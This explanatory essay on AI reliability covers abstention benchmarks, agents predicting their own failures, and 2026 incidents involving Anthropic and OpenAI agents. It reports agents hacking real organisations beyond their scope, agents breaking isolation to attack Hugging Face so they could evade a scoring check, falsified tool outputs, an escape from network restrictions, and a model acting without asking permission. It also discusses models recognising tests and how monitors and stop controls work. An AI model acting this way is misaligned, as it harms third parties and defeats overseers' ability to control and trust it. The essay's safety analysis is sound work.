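If nobody can read an agent's beliefs, it would help if the agent could report when it does not know something. Suppose a dog's owner asks a model how much of a drug to give at a prescribed dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram. The model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, taken from 20 data sets. Some questions rested on false premises or concerned events after the model's training, and others lacked necessary details. The researchers made some of the questions with missing details by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

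Results ranged from almost perfect abstention on one data set to almost none on a medical one. Size made little difference, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters doing about equally well. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without this training. These reasoning models often invented the missing details and gave a firm answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A carefully worded instruction helped, but allowing more reasoning generally made abstention worse.

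These models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the percentages do not describe current models. *AbstentionBench* also tests mostly known unknowns. For example, whoever deleted the dog's weight from a question knew it was missing.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it cannot. If that internal signal is reliable, a monitor could read it directly instead of relying on the model to report it.

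### Predicting success

An agent that could predict its own failures could call for help when it needed it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model, which could read the files but not run any tests, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt.

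| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after reading the finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during most attempts, but it fell about as much when the repair would succeed as when it would fail, so the drop was little use as a warning. Claude's average estimate moved closer to the true success rate, but its AUROC for telling successes from failures dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, close to guessing. Gemini was an exception, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. An agent that answered "27%" every time would have a perfect average but would not help anyone choose which repairs to check.

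Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, and 0.64 before and 0.55 after for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences may be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer.

They had more success when they told the reviewer to look for bugs. The share of failed repairs rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Since 72% of all the repairs failed, an operator who accepted everything with such a rating would accept about 32 faulty repairs per 100 reviewed, down from about 52. For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered the ratings of good and bad repairs equally, so the operator could have done as well by lowering the old ratings.

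Comparing several models did not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A detector that raises an alarm when models disagree would have missed most of the failures.

Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, whereas the reviewers in the later experiment became less confident. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but following the work did not reliably improve the estimates in either. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested newer models and reported that all of them still overestimated their success on tasks in a computer terminal. On the harder of two benchmarks, the estimates exceeded actual success by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All the models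 lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success fell.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. In text-based game worlds, the models learned to identify earlier which tasks they would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. They did not clearly learn to predict which attempts at the same task would fail, and the results for a simulated web shop were inconclusive. An operator could therefore use these estimates to assign tasks, but not yet to decide when to interrupt an attempt.

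### The Anthropic incidents

Two series of incidents in 2026 involved agents with false beliefs about their surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first. To measure hacking ability, the company had told its Claude models to find a secret on a simulated network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the models connected to the internet. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

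| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | The test machines had no internet access | They had live access |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The company it found was the intended target | The company was real. The model eventually recognised this in every run and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Everything it reached was part of the simulation | Its code ran on 15 real systems |
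| An internal research model, one run | At first, the same as Mythos 5 | The target was real. The model recognised this late in the run and stopped |

Mythos 5 had considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, as it in fact was, and wrote in its reasoning that its plan would then be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. But a real computer would certainly have shown that date, so by Bayes' rule the date could not count in favour of a simulation. When real security scanners later ran its code, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Unlike the strap in the drone example, the true explanation was one the model had considered, yet further evidence still did not correct its mistake.

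The designers wrongly believed that the environment was isolated and told the agent so in the prompt. Their mistake added to the agent's own uncertainty, because the prompt was its main evidence of isolation. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, though it also criticised how far Mythos 5 went, regardless of what the model believed. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. The newest model was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

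The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. A reviewer reading 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending each to work in isolation. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

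The agents were also mistaken about how they would be scored. According to the benchmark's creators, perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the prescribed way, and agents given such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. They soon had answers that would have earned full marks, but because of a paper they had read about the benchmark, they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's scoring program did not check transcripts. The agents seem to have attacked a real company mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could get around the check they expected.

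Unlike the Claude models that mistook real systems for simulated ones, these agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. If they had understood the scoring correctly, they would have lost their main reason for the attack but would still have been willing to cheat.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents were leaving one another messages in late June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed a vulnerability and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents were communicating again. The repair had fixed one fault, but the assumption that the agents were isolated was still false.

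The incident also undermines two assumptions that engineers make in testing. The first is that separate runs are independent trials. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and agents that share discoveries may all fail for the same reason, like cars that run the same software. The second is that the tested system cannot alter the record of its test. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

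The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They checked what they could by hand and caught errors. They also noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Tests that a model recognises

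Testing can show how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in a test. A car cannot tell a test track from a road in any way that matters, but a language model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Suppose it recognises a share q of the tests, misbehaves at rate g in those and at rate f in the others. The measured rate is then

(1 − q) f + q g.

If a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of the tests, developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 0.2%. Recognised tests also weaken the evidence from a clean record. By the rule of 3/n, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate. If the model failed to recognise only 600 of them, the bound rises to 0.5%, and if it recognised them all, the tests provide no bound. Developers also have to estimate the share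 of tests the model recognises, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

In the Anthropic incidents, the model made the opposite error, at first taking real systems for simulated ones in all six runs. Anthropic notes that tests of this kind commonly include realistic details, so a model cannot clearly tell from a realistic target that it has left the test. Making tests harder to recognise therefore also makes it harder for a model to tell when it is acting on real systems. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real must make that judgement correctly every time. Always acting as if the consequences might be real removes that requirement, but a model that does so may refuse some of the tests that developers use to measure dangerous abilities.

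Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Like the goal that Uber added after the Tempe crash, the new evaluations cover failures that have already happened.

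### Alarms and stop commands

A detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs is less useful for a language model than for a camera. The model's training text covers a very wide range of subjects, and the mistake in the Anthropic incidents was about which network a web page was on, so nothing in the page's text needed to look strange. Developers therefore monitor what agents do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft. Like a safety performance indicator, this monitoring can catch a failure whose cause nobody foresaw.

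False alarms remain a problem. A monitor that caught all six harmful runs in Anthropic's review and flagged 1% of the others would have raised 1,416 alarms, of which one in 236 would have been correct. A team reading old transcripts could manage that many, but it would be harder if every alarm interrupted work.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When Waymo's cars waited for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut, slow answers left them blocking the road. Stopping is a much better fallback for an agent in a sandbox than for a car in traffic, because a paused training run doesn't block anyone. Stopping is less safe once agents do practical work. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a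 hospital's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable.

Even when pausing an agent does no harm, the pause can come too late. Mythos 5's code was publicly available for only about an hour, but it reached 15 systems in that time. OpenAI has since shortened the delay between a command to stop and the stop itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a central control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command, without each experiment needing its own switch. People or software still have to decide to give the command. OpenAI also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September.

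An agent may also fail to ask for help. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model continued tasks without asking for permission, according to an interview with the company's head of safety systems quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Requiring an agent to ask when its confidence is low would not fix this, because the experiments on self-prediction found that confidence is usually too high. A rule tied to the type of action, such as spending money or contacting an outside system, does not depend on the agent judging its own chances, but the surrounding software must be able to recognise the action.

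### Safety cases for frontier training

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI before these incidents. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four categories of argument, the first being that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. That argument becomes harder to make as models improve, so developers have to rely more on containing and monitoring them.

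OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

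OpenAI's guidelines include several methods that safety engineers use to deal with uncertainty. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a second staff member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and if someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, this should trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store transcripts where agents cannot alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

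This narrow scope makes the argument easier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deployment "in a given context". Nobody can completely describe that context for a general-purpose agent on the internet. A training run, however, takes place on computers that the developer controls, which gives it something like an operational design domain. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. If they fail, that is evidence about those models, but the safety case has to hold for a model that is still in training and may become more capable than they are.

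Thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard. They define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit, and they argue that most work on making AI more reliable does not provide one. They also note that resilience, or recovery after a failure, does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. Anthropic's sketches likewise describe the ideal conclusion as a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A dissenting report and a veto can improve the reasons for going ahead, but they do not establish that limit.

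These methods might still have made a difference in July. A safety case for the ExploitGym runs would have had to list the agents' isolation as an assumption, and the outage on 4 July was a reason to doubt that assumption. Under the new guidelines, a dissenting reviewer could have asked for evidence that the replaced service no longer let agents leave messages for one another. OpenAI could have tested this with two agents in an afternoon before starting tens of thousands.
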